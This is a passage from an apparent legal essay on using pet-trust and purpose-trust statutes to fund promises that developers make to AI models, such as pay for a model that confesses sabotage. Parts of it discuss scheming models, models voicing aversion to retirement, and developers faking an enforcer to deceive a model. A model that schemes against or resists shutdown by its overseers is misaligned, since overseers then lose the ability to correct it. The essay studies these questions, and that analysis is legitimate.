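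The most workable rule is probably that the trust lasts until nobody holds a copy of the model's weights. Whether a copy exists is a question of fact, and a developer would have to destroy every copy to end the trust. Anthropic has publicly committed to storing weights, but the commitment names no one who could sue to enforce it, and a promise for the lifetime of the company gives little protection if the company fails. Other developers may not have promised as much. A user of OpenAI's developer forum, in *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, asked the company to publish a clear policy on what happens to the weights of withdrawn models. A cautious settlor would have the trust pay for storage and keep a copy with someone other than the developer, although a developer worried about theft may refuse to let the weights leave its own computers.

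Storing the model's weights keeps the trust going but may not benefit the model. The essay *Model weight preservation* welcomes Anthropic's commitments as a precedent but argues that the case for storage as a direct benefit to the models is weaker, and philosophically more fraught, than it first seems. That is a good reason not to count storage as the payment, but a weak objection to using it to measure the trust's term, because the term only has to keep the money available until the trustees can spend it.

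Some models' statements suggest that they regard retirement as the end. Fiora Starlight, writing for the research lab Anima Labs, reports in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (2026) that many models, especially older Claude models, are strongly averse to retirement. She quotes Claude Opus 4 describing its own as "Not transformed into something else, not continued in a new form. Just done." Anthropic's interviews gave milder results. Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about being retired, and Opus 3 described itself as "at peace" with it. Anthropic warns that such answers depend on the context and on how much the model trusts the company, and the same caution applies to Starlight's evidence. Because models seem to differ, a developer should find out what the model it is bargaining with would consider its end, and record the answer in the trust document.

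### Copies, altered versions and successors

A dog is one animal in one place, whereas thousands of copies of an AI model can run at once. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) opens with a story set in 2030. A Claude agent makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up someone's home internet connection, and works with AI systems from several other companies. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the home network has been connecting through a defence contractor's network. Some of the AIs involved no longer exist, and nobody will admit responsibility for the one that approved the connection. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib ask whether the story contains one Claude or eighteen.

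They distinguish two kinds of identity. "Thin" identity connects what an AI does to a human who may have to answer for it. "Thick" identity picks out the AI itself as a lasting agent with coherent goals, so that the law can penalize it. If the penalty falls on a different AI, the one that did the damage has no reason to behave better. Likewise, a trust that pays the wrong AI gives the right one no reason to confess. Thin identity is easy to establish here because everyone knows which developer made the promise, so only thick identity is difficult.

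The three doubt that any single technical unit, such as a model, a running copy or a conversation, reliably identifies an agent with its own goals. They propose a new kind of corporation that humans would own and AIs would run, with a secure digital certificate to show which acts were the corporation's. AIs that needed the corporation's money and computing power would share control only with AIs that had the same goals, so stable agents would emerge over time. The proposal is ingenious, but it requires legislation and a good deal of time, and a developer that wants a confession from a model in 2027 has neither. Identification is easier for the trust, because it involves only one party to one bargain and the drafter can stipulate who that is. The drafter has three plausible choices.

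A trust could cover only the running copy of the AI that agrees to the deal. That copy's conversation may last an hour, so the trust would end almost as soon as it began. The copy would also have to care about a payment that it would not be there to receive.

**One set of weights.** Under this definition, every copy of the same model counts as the same AI. The trustees can take a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code calculated from the whole file that changes if anyone alters the file. This works better than a microchip in a cat, which only shows that the animal carries the right chip. Swapping one copy of the model for another does no harm, since the copies are identical.

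The weakness of the fingerprint is that any change to the weights makes the model count as a new one. Developers regularly change the weights by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further. Redwood Research's own plan calls for fine-tuning the model on documents about the deal. If the developer kept its side of the bargain by doing this after the trust document recorded the fingerprint, the trust would not cover the resulting model. The developer should therefore do the training first, or the trustees should add the fingerprint of each altered version.

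**The model and its descendants.** A trust could also cover fine-tuned versions and successors automatically. This recreates the problem that worried the California committee, since a family of models has no natural end. It may also pay the wrong party. An owner who loves a dog will probably be happy to feed its puppies, but if the money went to a successor with different goals, CoCo-Q would have gained nothing by confessing. Other models might be glad to see a descendant benefit. Opus 3, for example, said in its retirement interview that it hoped its "spark" would endure in future models. The model that makes the deal should decide whether its descendants are covered, and the trust should close the list of beneficiaries on a fixed date, as a California pet trust does.

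Automatically covering altered versions of the model would also make fraud easier. If the trustees had to consult the AI on how to spend the money, a developer that wanted the money back could fine-tune the model until it recommended returning the whole fund, then present it to the trustees under its old name. This would be the housekeeper's trick, except that the substitute could also advise the trustees. Because the name would not reveal the change, the trustees would have to compare the model's fingerprint with the one on record, and they would need enough access to the developer's computers to do that.

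Arbel and colleagues' idea of thick identity suggests a fairer test, in which a fine-tuned version still counts if it has the same goals as the model that made the bargain. Redwood Research expects that investigators will have tools for reading a model's motives. Until they do, the test will have to be a fingerprint, even though it may exclude versions that should be included.

### A trust funded in 2027

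Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a developer puts $10 million into a purpose trust for one model. The trustees may spend a little at once. As in Redwood Research's plan, they must hold the rest until the world is stable and investigators have cleared the model, and nobody knows when that will be. They are then to spend it on computing time for the model or on causes it has chosen.

Under the twenty-one-year limit in the model text of UTC section 409(1), the enforcer's power to sue ends on 1 March 2048. The UPC's equivalent is stricter on its face, because it lets the trustee carry out the trust for twenty-one years "but no longer". If the payout conditions are met in 2045, the trustees have about three years to pay. If they are met in 2050, the limit will have passed about two years earlier, even though nobody has broken a promise.

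The table compares the possible terms, on the assumption that the conditions are met in 2050.

| Term | When it ends | Result in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| 21 years (UTC and UPC model text) | 1 March 2048 | No enforceable payment |
| 90 years (Arizona's limit for purpose trusts) | 1 March 2117 | Payment, with 67 years to spare |
| Until the developer retires the model | Perhaps 2028 | No payment |
| Until nobody stores the weights | Unknown | Payment, if a copy survives |
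| No limit (Delaware) | When the trustees have carried out the purpose | Payment |

The two storage and retirement terms can run in full only if the developer sets up the trust in a state without a shorter fixed limit. A clause that makes the trust last as long as the model exists does not override a statute that ends it after twenty-one years.

The limit would reduce the value of the promise long before 2048. Suppose the AI trusts the trustees completely but thinks there is only a 60 per cent chance that the conditions will be met in time. The $10 million is then worth at most $6 million to it, and the developer would have to offer nearly $17 million to make up the difference. The developer could also recover the money by withholding its agreement until 2048, if that agreement were needed to declare the world settled.

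The drafter could make the deadline help the AI by requiring the trustees to spend everything by the end of 2047, whether or not the conditions had been met. The AI would then know the latest date it could expect payment, which it would not know under an open-ended escrow. But if the tools for detecting cheating had not arrived by then, the developer might have to pay a model that had cheated. This arrangement works best when the payment is a donation. Trustees can give money to a charity on a particular day in 2047, but computing time bought that day is useless unless somebody is still willing to run the model.

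Arizona's ninety years would probably be enough for most developers and most AIs. A trust with no time limit needs some other way to end. Otherwise, if its conditions are never met, trustees' fees might use up the whole fund, which would help the AI no more than a trust that ended too soon. For the plan as Redwood Research describes it, the best arrangement seems to be a trust in a state with a long limit or none, a fingerprint of the covered weights, and a final date in the document, perhaps 2100, on which the trustees must give whatever is left to causes the model chose. An AI that confesses in 2027 would still have to rely on somebody to compare the fingerprints, and to object if the developer announced in 2035 that the model no longer existed.

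## Who may enforce the trust in court

The enforcer would be responsible for comparing the fingerprints and objecting to a false announcement. The power to do so comes partly from the trust document and partly from the statute. A small pet trust is the simplest example of how the two work together.

Suppose a man leaves $60,000 in trust for his dog. His cousin is the trustee and pays a neighbour $250 a month to keep the dog. His sister is the enforcer, and his nephew gets whatever is left when the dog dies. After a year the cousin stops paying the neighbour.

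### From the trust document to the judge

Under UTC section 408(b), the sister can sue the cousin because the document names her as enforcer. If it named nobody, a judge could appoint an enforcer. The section also lets "a person having an interest in the welfare of the animal" ask the court to appoint or remove an enforcer. The neighbour could use this rule if there were no enforcer, or if the sister sided with the cousin and refused to act. Under the model wording, she could not sue the cousin herself, but could ask for a new enforcer, who would then sue. The court might well appoint her, because the drafters' comment (reproduced by the Animal Legal & Historical Center) recommends someone who has shown an interest in the animal's welfare. The drafters took the rule on petitions from guardianship law, which lets a person concerned about an incapacitated adult file petitions on that adult's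 behalf.

Under section 2-907(c)(4) of the Uniform Probate Code, even someone with no connection to the pet may ask the court to appoint an enforcer if the trust document doesn't name one. But the section has no express rule for removing an enforcer whom the owner chose. A neighbour who wanted to replace an inactive enforcer would have to rely on the court's general power to make orders that carry out the owner's intent.

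UTC section 409(2), on purposes other than animals, leaves out the interested-person rule of section 408(b).

In 2008 a California committee asked whether people with no connection to an animal should be able to petition under the UPC wording. Legislators rewrote the California Probate Code's *Trusts for care of animals* (1991) that same year, and anyone interested in the animal's welfare may now petition the court directly about the trust, as may a charity whose main activity is caring for animals. Massachusetts went further and let any "charitable organization" petition, which Aflatooni thinks may be too broad, while Delaware excluded people with only a general public interest in the animal's welfare. Idaho lets an "interested person" enforce a purpose trust, but there the phrase means heirs, creditors and others with a claim on the property. An Idaho judge may also enforce the trust personally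 until there is an enforcer.

Connecticut dropped the interested-person rule and instead requires the owner to choose a trust protector. If the trustee has misused the money, the protector can ask the Attorney General to go to court, but the Attorney General must agree that the case deserves it. In an example from a Connecticut probate judge, the protector is the dead owner's brother, who notices that the trustee of a $140,000 pet trust has bought a new car and taken a lot of holidays. He can ask the court to replace the trustee.

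The Nevada Revised Statutes' *Validity of trust providing for care of one or more animals* (2001) probably has the weakest design, because it gives the trustee the power to enforce the trust. This does not help when the trustee is at fault, although someone with a "demonstrated interest" in the animal's welfare may ask the court for a different trustee.

### What an enforcer can demand

An enforcer can do little without information about the trust's money. Section 110(b) of the UTC gives an enforcer under section 408 or 409 the rights of a "qualified beneficiary" to receive notices and give consents. A qualified beneficiary is, roughly, someone who can receive money from the trust now or would receive it if the trust ended today. Aflatooni explains that this entitles the enforcer to ask for the trustee's annual report, which must list the trust's property, debts, income and spending, and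 the trustee's own pay. In the example, the sister would see that payments to the neighbour had stopped and could take the report to a judge.

California also lets an enforcer, on reasonable request, inspect the animal and the place where it lives, as well as the books. The enforcer has a say in decanting too, which is when a trustee moves the property into a new trust with different terms. Under California Probate Code section 19523, the trustee may do this only as far as the law would allow if each animal were an individual, and the enforcer consents on the animal's behalf.

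The rules on regular accounts vary more:

| Law | When the trustee must account | Who receives the account |
|---|---|---|
| UPC 2-907 | Only if a court or the trust document requires it | Whoever the court or document specifies |
| California | Every year, if the trust holds more than $40,000 | Those who would take the money if the animal were dead, and animal charities that ask in writing |
| Oklahoma | When other law requires it, if the trust holds more than $20,000 | The enforcer, the caretaker and the remainder taker |
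| Connecticut | Every year, whatever the amount | The trust protector |

California's bill originally had no duty to account. Amendments added one with a $5,000 threshold, then raised the threshold to $40,000, which the legislature has not changed since 2008. Oklahoma has not amended its pet section, *Validity of a trust for the care of domestic or pet* (Oklahoma Statutes, 2010), since enacting it. *An Act Concerning the Creation of a Trust* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2009) required trustees to sign their accounts under penalty of false statement, and Connecticut still requires this.

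Oklahoma's version of the UTC took effect on 1 November 2025 and also applies to existing trusts. Swain's *What Trustees Need To Know About Oklahoma’s New Trust Code* says that Oklahoma trustees previously had no general duty to report unless someone asked. They must now send a yearly report to anyone who receives or may receive distributions. The pet section entitles the enforcer to any accounts that other law requires, so the enforcer of a larger pet trust should now get a yearly report without asking. The $20,000 exemption probably survives, because the new code stops a trust document from waiving the notices, whereas the exemption is in a statute.

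The thresholds exempt many pet trusts. Aflatooni cites an estimate that the average one holds between $10,000 and $35,000, which is below California's threshold. Beyer defends light paperwork because it makes it easier to find trustees, who often serve unpaid. Aflatooni replies that the duties to account and to keep trust money separate prevent theft, and recommends yearly accounts unless the owner waives them. California's threshold matters less for expensive animals. The Daily Journal's *Boning up on pet trusts* notes that a couple of horses can cost more than $40,000 a year, and predicts that animal charities will regularly ask for accounts.

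An AI compensation trust would not be a pet trust, and no threshold would matter for one holding $10 million. In a state that uses the UTC's wording, the trust's enforcer could ask for the annual report under section 110(b).

### Who has a reason to sue

The sister has every power she needs to help the dog, but no financial reason to use them. Any money she wins goes to the neighbour and the dog, and she may have a lawyer's bill if she loses. Section 408 does not provide for her to be paid, so she can recover her costs only if the trust document or the judge allows it.

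The nephew's position is very different. Suppose the dog has ten years to live and costs $3,000 a year. Ignoring interest and expenses, $30,000 of the $60,000 will go to the nephew when it dies. If the dog dies next week, he gets the whole $60,000 now. If the cousin buys cheaper food or refuses an operation, the nephew gets a little more than $30,000. If a judge decides that the dog needs only $30,000, the nephew gets the other half immediately instead of in ten years. He would gain enough from any of these outcomes to justify hiring a lawyer, but none of them helps the dog.

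The nephew can still help enforce the trust. If the cousin steals from it, the nephew loses money too, so he is much more likely than the sister to do something about it. This may be why Colorado, Massachusetts and Oklahoma list the remainder taker among the people who can enforce a pet trust. But he will protect the dog only against theft, because he has no reason to complain if the cousin spends too little, which is the complaint the dog most needs someone to make.

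California's rule on accounts makes the imbalance worse. The yearly account goes automatically to the people who would take the money if the animal were dead, but the enforcer has to ask to see the books. So the nephew would regularly receive evidence that the trust was too large, while the sister might never learn that the neighbour had gone unpaid.

The neighbour would notice at once. Beyer calls the caretaker the actual beneficiary of a pet trust, and owners often make the caretaker the enforcer too. Her interests are closer to the dog's than the nephew's are, since her income stops when the dog dies. But she gets $250 a month whether or not she buys good food, and she might secretly replace the dog when it dies to keep the payments coming, as the housekeeper did with the three black cats.

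Aflatooni sees an advantage in an outsider who gets nothing from the trust, because such a person has no financial reason to keep quiet about abuse. But an outsider also has no financial reason to spend a year in court. Aflatooni proposes a network of people who can go to court, including charities, caretakers, remainder takers and the Attorney General. An animal charity seems the best of these, since it has paid staff whose job is to care about the animal.

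### Who could speak for a model

Section 409 has no interested-person rule, so a developer would have to write one into the trust document and decide who had an interest in the model's welfare.

The developer would be the worst choice of enforcer, even though it knows the model best and may employ people who worry about the model's interests, as Anthropic employs Kyle Fish. As the settlor, it gets back unneeded property by default, so it is in the nephew's position with $10 million at stake instead of $30,000. Unlike the nephew, who can only wait for the dog to die, the developer could refuse to run the model and then argue, as Marie Holzmann's parents could, that there was nothing left to spend the money on. It also holds most of the evidence and probably chose the enforcer. If it copied Oklahoma's list of enforcers into the trust document, it would be entitled to sue on the model's behalf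 while standing to gain if the trust failed.

A developer does have one reason to keep its promise to a model, which is that later models may learn of a breach and refuse its offers. This is a real incentive in 2028, when the developer may be bargaining with a new model every few months, but it may be gone by the time the money falls due, because the developer may have no more bargains to make.

Users may care about a particular model, as GPT-4o's subscribers did. But those subscribers wanted to keep using the model, which may not match the model's preferences, and a judge could hardly give every subscriber a right to be heard. Delaware's exclusion of people with only a general interest would be a sensible limit here.

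Independent researchers who study AI welfare would fit the drafters' idea of someone who has shown an interest. But they may rely on developers for access to the models, and an individual researcher may die before the trust ends. An advocacy group, like an animal charity, can outlast its founders. The trust document should name the group, because a clause that let any charity enforce the trust, as the Massachusetts rule does, would include charities that campaign against AI rights.

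The word "welfare" is also a problem, because a judge who had to find that someone was interested in a model's welfare might first have to decide whether a model has welfare at all. A trust document that appointed people to make sure the trustees kept their promises would avoid that question.

Someone might also object that giving an AI a representative indirectly treats it as a person. Susan Hankin, a law professor whom Aflatooni cites, observed that borrowing from guardianship law gives animals a status similar to a person's. A commenter on Nardo's proposal for making credible commitments to AIs predicted that courts would take an AI's legal representative to imply personhood, like that of a child or a corporation. But California treats an animal as if it were an individual when a trustee rewrites its trust, and nobody takes this to mean that the animal is a person. A cautious drafter could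 still give the enforcer a right to hold the trustees to the document without describing her as the AI's guardian.

### A complaint from the model

Suppose a model tells the enforcer that the trustees promised it computing time in March and that it has received none by June. The enforcer could ask the trustees for their report and, if it showed no spending on computing time, petition the court to order the spending. The judge could then decide the case from the trustees' own accounts, without having to accept the model as a witness.

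For this to work, the model needs a way to reach the enforcer, but the developer controls its inputs and outputs. California's right to inspect the animal suggests a remedy. The trust document could let the enforcer question the model at reasonable intervals, after someone has checked its fingerprint, and could forbid the developer to change the questions or answers. A developer that suspects the model of scheming will not want it to communicate privately with the enforcer, and could reasonably insist on reading the exchange, as long as it could not edit it.

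Complaints may also be false or manipulative. Another participant in the discussion of Nardo's proposal worried that people would reward the models that were best at pleading their case, and others thought that society would be easier to manipulate if prominent people had obligations to an AI. These are good reasons to limit the enforcer's job to making the trustees follow the trust document, and to let her decline to act on a complaint that the accounts do not support. She would have to listen to the AI, but she would not have to follow its instructions as a lawyer would.

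### Whether the AI would believe it

An enforcer may make a developer's promise to an AI more credible. The AI only has to believe that a judge would listen to a human with a right to sue, as courts already do, and not that a judge would recognize the AI's own rights. Crawford reads the beneficiary principle to mean that someone with a legal claim should watch the trustee, which also supports having an enforcer.

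Nardo relies on the same idea but gives the human a stronger motive. The developer would sign separate contracts with several people whom the AIs had chosen, preferably in different countries. Each person would publicly recommend that AIs work for the developer, and the developer would pay that person if the AIs complied and their plans for the money were acceptable. Because the money would legally belong to these people, they would have a strong reason to sue the developer for it. Each would also promise the AIs to spend it as they asked, but no court could enforce that promise. In a trust, by contrast, the trustees must spend the money as the document directs, but the enforcer gains nothing by suing them.

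Two participants in the discussion of Nardo's proposal questioned relying on the law. One had come to think that most of the credibility would come from particular people's record of keeping promises, and little from the law. The other doubted that an AI would expect fair treatment from human courts in a dispute with humans, whoever represented it. If they are right, the choice of enforcer matters more than the enforcer's legal powers. An AI might trust a well-known researcher with weak legal rights more than an obscure law firm with strong ones. A developer can avoid this choice by giving strong legal rights to someone the AI already trusts, and should probably pay that person enough to cover the cost of suing.

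The AI must also believe that the enforcer exists. Suppose it thinks the trustees have a 40 per cent chance of paying if nobody can sue them and an 80 per cent chance if an enforcer can. A promise of $10 million is then worth $8 million to an AI that is sure the enforcer exists and $4 million to one that is sure she doesn't. If the AI thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that she exists, the promise is worth $5 million, and most of the developer's spending on a good enforcer is wasted.

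A developer could easily invent the enforcer. It can write a trust document, forge her emails and train the model on false reports of her appointment. Redwood Research's plan to train the model on documents about the deal does not help if the model knows that developers can do this. A live video call would be harder to fake, as would public statements she made in many places long before the negotiation. An AI that can browse the internet freely could check such things for itself, but it would be harder for its developer to monitor. The models whose confessions a developer most needs are likely to be the ones it controls most tightly, and they would have the least chance of finding out whether the enforcer is real.

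## The power of courts to reduce the amount

An enforcer can stop a trustee from stealing or neglecting the money, but she can do much less when a judge decides that the settlor provided too much. Most pet-trust statutes let judges reduce the amount, under what Glassman calls the excess funds provision. In her example, an owner leaves $100,000 for a pet and a court finds that its care requires only $70,000. The other $30,000 goes to somebody else while the pet is still alive.

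### The wording

Under UPC section 2-907(c)(6), a court can reduce a pet trust only if the amount "substantially exceeds" what the intended use requires. Under UTC section 408(c), a court can do so if the value simply "exceeds" what that use requires. UTC section 409(3) applies the same looser test to trusts with other non-charitable purposes, so that test would apply to an AI compensation trust in a state with the UTC's wording.

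Glassman could not find out why the UTC's drafters dropped "substantially", because a model law has no legislative history. She saw no difference in how judges reason under the two versions. In *Protecting Pets*, a column for estate planners, Skarbnik (2015) describes both versions as letting a court reduce the amount when it merely exceeds what the use requires.

The word "substantially" probably matters only in close cases. Suppose an owner expects her dog's care to cost $70,000 and adds $10,000 in case the vet's bills rise. A judge could hardly call the extra $10,000 a substantial excess, but might release it under the UTC's wording. A judge who treated a sensible reserve as part of what the care requires would leave the money in the trust under either wording.

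The two texts also measure different things, which could matter much more to an AI. The UPC compares the amount the settlor transferred with the amount the use requires, while the UTC uses the value of the trust property, presumably on the day the court considers it. Suppose a developer puts $10 million into escrow in 2027, and the promised computing time still costs $10 million in 2050. If the fund grew at 5 per cent a year, it would hold about $30.7 million by then. On a literal reading of the UPC there is no excess, because the developer transferred exactly what the computing time costs. Under the UTC, a judge could release about $20.7 million.

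Some states apply the UPC's stricter test to every kind of purpose. Utah Code's *Honorary trusts* uses a single reduction clause, which includes the word "substantially", for both pets and other non-charitable purposes. A court would be less likely to reduce an AI compensation trust in Utah than under section 409(3), but Utah limits such a trust to twenty-one years.

### How a cut happens

Neither model law states who may ask for a reduction. Section 410(b) of the UTC lists the people who may apply to change or end a trust on the usual grounds, but it does not mention reductions under sections 408 and 409. In practice the request tends to come from whoever manages the money or hopes to receive it. The executors asked in the case of Leona Helmsley's dog, and a trustee in the case of the Abels cats.

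The model laws do not specify what evidence a judge should use either. A judge has to compare the trust's assets with a forecast of the cost of care, which depends on the animal's yearly expenses, the number of years it is likely to live, and the trust's other expenses. Massachusetts lets a pet trust pay reasonable trustee fees, Oregon lets it pay a court-appointed enforcer, and Virginia lets it pay for a burial if the trust document provides for one. Aflatooni warns that if a judge overlooks such expenses, the money may run out before the animal dies.

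He discusses *In re Stewart's Estate*, a 1979 Pennsylvania case that predates the statutes but shows how a court can calculate a reduction. A woman had left about $76,000 for the care of three cats, one aged fourteen and two aged thirteen. The court treated the gift as an honorary trust and cut it to $5,000, taking account of the cost of food and $75 a month for a caretaker. It reasoned that she had wanted a large part of the money to go to a college, and that leaving it in the trust would expose it to tax.

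Aflatooni estimates that the three cats cost $1,287 a year, so $5,000 would have lasted a little under four years. He thinks the cats would most likely have died by then, but that a court should also allow for a long-lived cat or an unexpected vet's bill. Here the allowance would have cost the college little. On his figures, and ignoring interest, about $10,200 would have kept all three cats until they were twenty-one, and the court could still have released nearly $66,000.

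Neither model law specifies when a court may reduce the amount, so a judge may do so on the first day of the trust, when the forecast of how much it will need is least reliable, or years later. Neither law provides a way to return the money to the trust if the forecast turns out to be too low.

### Where the released money goes

Released money goes wherever the settlor directs in the trust document, as the official comment in the *Uniform Trust Code* (National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, 2000) confirms. The default rules apply only when the document is silent.

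If the settlor is dead, the UTC sends the money to her successors in interest, which the comment defines as the people who take under her will or, if she left no effective will, her heirs. The UPC sends it to whoever takes under the will's residuary clause, which disposes of the rest of the estate, and otherwise to the heirs. Aflatooni criticizes the UPC's list because it leaves out an owner who is still alive. If an owner lost the capacity to look after her dog, a court could release part of the dog's money to other people while she still needed it herself.

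States have adjusted these rules. The Massachusetts General Court's *Trust for care of an animal* combines the two lists, following the trust document first, then the living settlor, the residuary clause and the heirs. In New York, the money goes to the owner's estate if the document gives no directions, according to the Animal Legal & Historical Center. The committee that adapted the UTC for Kansas changed "must be distributed" to "may be distributed", which arguably allows a judge to find an excess and leave it in the trust.

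These defaults suit people better than companies, which have no wills or heirs. While a developer still exists, a court would presumably return the excess to it as settlor. If another company had bought it, or it had gone bankrupt, the successors in interest might be the buyer or the creditors, but the drafters' comment does not consider this. The developer, a buyer and the creditors would each have a reason to ask for the largest possible reduction.

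### Why a grandson's trust is safer

Courts have nothing quite like this power over trusts for people. If a woman puts $5 million in trust for her grandson, his cousins cannot ask a judge to release $4 million of it on the ground that a child can live very well on the rest.

The UTC lets courts change ordinary trusts, but no section lets them reduce the amount in one just because it is too large. Under section 411, the beneficiaries can change or end a trust if they all agree and either the settlor also agrees or the court finds that the change does not defeat a material purpose. Section 412 allows changes that further the trust's purposes in circumstances the settlor did not anticipate. Section 415 allows courts to correct mistakes proved by clear and convincing evidence, and section 416 allows changes that achieve the settlor's tax aims. Section 414 lets a trustee end a trust worth less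 than $50,000 if it costs too much to run.

A court also cannot reduce the amount just because the trust is odd. Aflatooni quotes a commentator on Delaware's pet statute, who points out that a settlor must be of sound mind but may otherwise make an estate plan as eccentric or unjust as she likes.

Charitable trusts are a closer comparison. Under the comment to section 413, a court may end part of a charitable trust if its property is "more than sufficient to satisfy the trust's current purposes". A fund to repair one church roof, like a fund for a cat, can hold more money than will ever be needed. A fund for a person can hardly have this problem, because the person can always find another use for the money. The surplus from the roof fund must still go to something consistent with the donor's charitable purposes, and section 413 normally keeps it from returning to the donor or the heirs. The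 surplus from the cat's fund goes by default to the owner's family, who may well have asked the court to reduce the trust.

### Which states have the clause

In 2010 Glassman counted 44 state pet-trust statutes and found that 36 had a clause letting courts reduce the amount in trust, although her conclusion gives the number as 34. The eight without it were those of California, Colorado, Delaware, Georgia, Idaho, Oregon, Washington and Wisconsin. Aflatooni's 2011 list has seven states. He adds Oklahoma, omits Wisconsin, and leaves out Idaho because it has no pet statute from which legislators could have removed the clause.

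Both lists are now out of date. ASPCA's *Pet Trust Laws*, last updated in September 2023, warns owners that some states let a court cut or redirect the money but does not name those states. It does record which statutes legislatures have replaced. Wisconsin's 2013 replacement follows the UTC's wording, so the state probably no longer belongs on either list. Six states have passed their first pet-trust statutes since Glassman wrote, and at least Massachusetts included a reduction clause. If the other five (Kentucky, Louisiana, Minnesota, Mississippi and West Virginia) kept the clause along with the rest of the uniform wording, about forty-two states now have it and eight do not.

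| What a judge must find before cutting a pet trust | Examples |
|---|---|
| The value exceeds what the intended use requires | Maine, Pennsylvania |
| The amount substantially exceeds what the intended use requires | Montana, New York, Utah |
| The amount substantially exceeds it, and a cut will not seriously harm the animal | Massachusetts |
| No express power to cut, but a general power to make orders that carry out the owner's intent | California, Colorado, Washington |
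| No express power to cut | Delaware, Georgia, Idaho, Oklahoma, Oregon |

The general power in California, Colorado and Washington comes from the UPC. Aflatooni thinks it could include a power to reduce the amount, but he knew of no case that had tested this. He would limit it to problems the legislature had not foreseen.

Massachusetts requires the court to find "no substantial adverse impact in the care, maintenance, health or appearance" of the animal before reducing the amount. Hawaii had a similar requirement in the statute that Aflatooni read, which the legislature replaced in 2021. The requirement is useful because the judge's forecast of the animal's needs may be wrong. If the forecast were always right, the requirement would add nothing, since taking away money that the animal does not need cannot hurt it. A judge who must make a separate finding about harm has to consider what happens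 if the animal lives longer than expected or falls ill, and will probably leave a larger reserve.

This map of state laws can mislead someone drafting a trust that is not for an animal, most clearly in Oregon. Idaho is the most promising state because its purpose-trust statute, which covers both pets and AIs, had no reduction clause when Glassman and Aflatooni examined it. The legislature amended the statute in 2020, however, so a drafter would need to check the current text.

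### How Oregon dropped the clause for pets

Oregon's first pet-trust statute, passed in 2001, gave judges no power to reduce the amount in a trust. The next year, a committee of twelve began comparing the state's trust law with the Uniform Trust Code (UTC). Vollmar (2006), who co-chaired the committee, writes in *The Oregon Uniform Trust Code and Comments* that it aimed to keep existing Oregon law unless there was a very good reason to change it, and to promote uniformity by adopting as much of the UTC as seemed desirable.

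The aims conflicted on pet trusts, and the committee chose uniformity. According to Glassman, the committee saw no reason to keep property in a pet trust once a judge had found it excessive. Senate Bill 275, which went to the legislature in 2005, therefore included the UTC's clause.

The Oregon Humane Society then said at a hearing that it would testify against the bill unless the clause was removed. Susan Gary, the committee's other co-chair, told Glassman that the clause was removed for this reason and that the society never had to testify. In May 2005 a committee member told a House subcommittee that the clause had been deleted over worries that it took power from the owner and gave it to the court. The member argued that anyone with the capacity to create a trust should be able to put as much into it as they want. The governor signed the bill on 29 June, and it took effect on 1 January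 2006.

The deletion applies only to pet trusts. In the Oregon Legislature's *Chapter 130 — Uniform Trust Code*, the pet section has no reduction clause, but the section on other non-charitable purposes still lets a court release whatever "exceeds the amount required for the intended use". Advocates lobbied for pets, but Glassman's account mentions nobody who did so for the other purposes. A developer that chose Oregon for its reputation for protecting pet trusts would not get the same protection for a trust that pays an AI system. Oregon does, however, allow a purpose trust to last ninety years.

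In 2019 Oregon added a third kind of purpose trust, the stewardship trust, which serves a business purpose and can own a company. The section of the statute on stewardship trusts has no clause letting courts reduce the amount. A developer might argue that paying a model to reveal sabotage is a business purpose, but it would be the first to try, and a court might still apply the general rule on purpose trusts.

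### The case against the clause

Glassman wants the Uniform Law Commission to delete the clause from both model laws, and expects states to follow. Her main reason is that American law lets people leave their property as they please. A parent may leave everything to one child, or give money on condition that a child marries within a religion, and no judge asks whether this is fair. She also argues that the owner knows better than a judge what care the animal is used to. She thinks the clause encourages relatives to go to court, which may discourage owners from setting up pet trusts. Finally, she sees the clause as a relic of the time when people kept animals for work, and contrasts that time with the $45.5 billion Americans spent on pets in 2009.

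The least convincing of these criticisms is that the clause reflects an old-fashioned attitude to animals. Section 409(3) applies the same rule to a trust for a grave, and courts can reduce an overfunded charity's funds. In all these trusts, no beneficiary can simply keep the surplus. There is also little evidence that the clause deters owners. Glassman gives no example of anyone who decided against a pet trust because of it, and Aflatooni notes that these statutes have produced hardly any litigation.

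Her argument about the owner's knowledge is better, because the clause depends on the use the owner *intended*. If a woman has fed her dog on fresh chicken for eight years, a judge who allows only for dry food has changed the purpose of the trust without admitting it. Glassman goes further and treats a large sum as a sign that the owner wanted to keep up the animal's way of life whatever happened. The sum can be some evidence of this, but if it were conclusive, no amount could ever exceed the intended use and the clause would have no effect. A judge needs other evidence, such as instructions in the trust document or a record of what the owner spent while she was alive.

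The usual defence of the clause is that money an animal cannot use benefits nobody. Crawford, who would cap what people can put into purpose trusts, clearly has some sympathy with this. Aflatooni considers a version of the defence based on disclaimers. A person who inherits more than she wants can disclaim (refuse) part of it, and the money passes to someone else, often with a tax saving. An animal cannot do this, so a court has to do it on the animal's behalf, which is roughly what happened in *Stewart*. He finds the general appeal to waste less persuasive, because people disagree about what waste is, and a judge who dislikes pet trusts may see waste in any of them.

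But the surplus in a pet trust still goes to somebody when the animal dies. Glassman's best argument is that by then everyone will know the exact surplus, whereas a judge who acts earlier has to guess. If the judge guesses too low, the caretaker must pay the bills herself, give the animal to a shelter, or have it put down. Most pet trusts are for cats and dogs and will last only five or ten years. In the earlier example of a $60,000 trust for a dog that needs $30,000, the nephew would have to wait ten years for the other half, which the trustee could invest in the meantime. That delay is worth accepting to make sure the dog keeps its home.

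For an ordinary pet trust, the clause letting courts reduce the amount seems to do more harm than good. The case against it weakens as the trust gets longer, because the people due to receive the surplus may die before the trust ends. A trust for a young parrot could last sixty years. An AI compensation trust that lasts as long as somebody stores the model's weights might never end, in which case nobody could wait until the end to see what was left.

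### Aflatooni's narrower test

Aflatooni would keep the power but limit it to situations like those in which a court could change an ordinary trust. A court could reduce the amount only if the owner had made a clear mistake in funding or drafting the trust, something unforeseen had happened, or the cut would save tax in a way that furthered the owner's wishes. The cut also could not have a substantial adverse effect on the animal. If an owner planned $30,000 worth of care for a dog, a judge could not release $20,000 merely because similar care was available for $10,000. But if she had meant to leave money directly to relatives and mistakenly put her whole estate into the pet trust, a judge could take out the relatives' money.

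This is a sensible compromise because it stops relatives from reopening the owner's choices just because they would have chosen differently, but still lets a court correct an obvious mistake.

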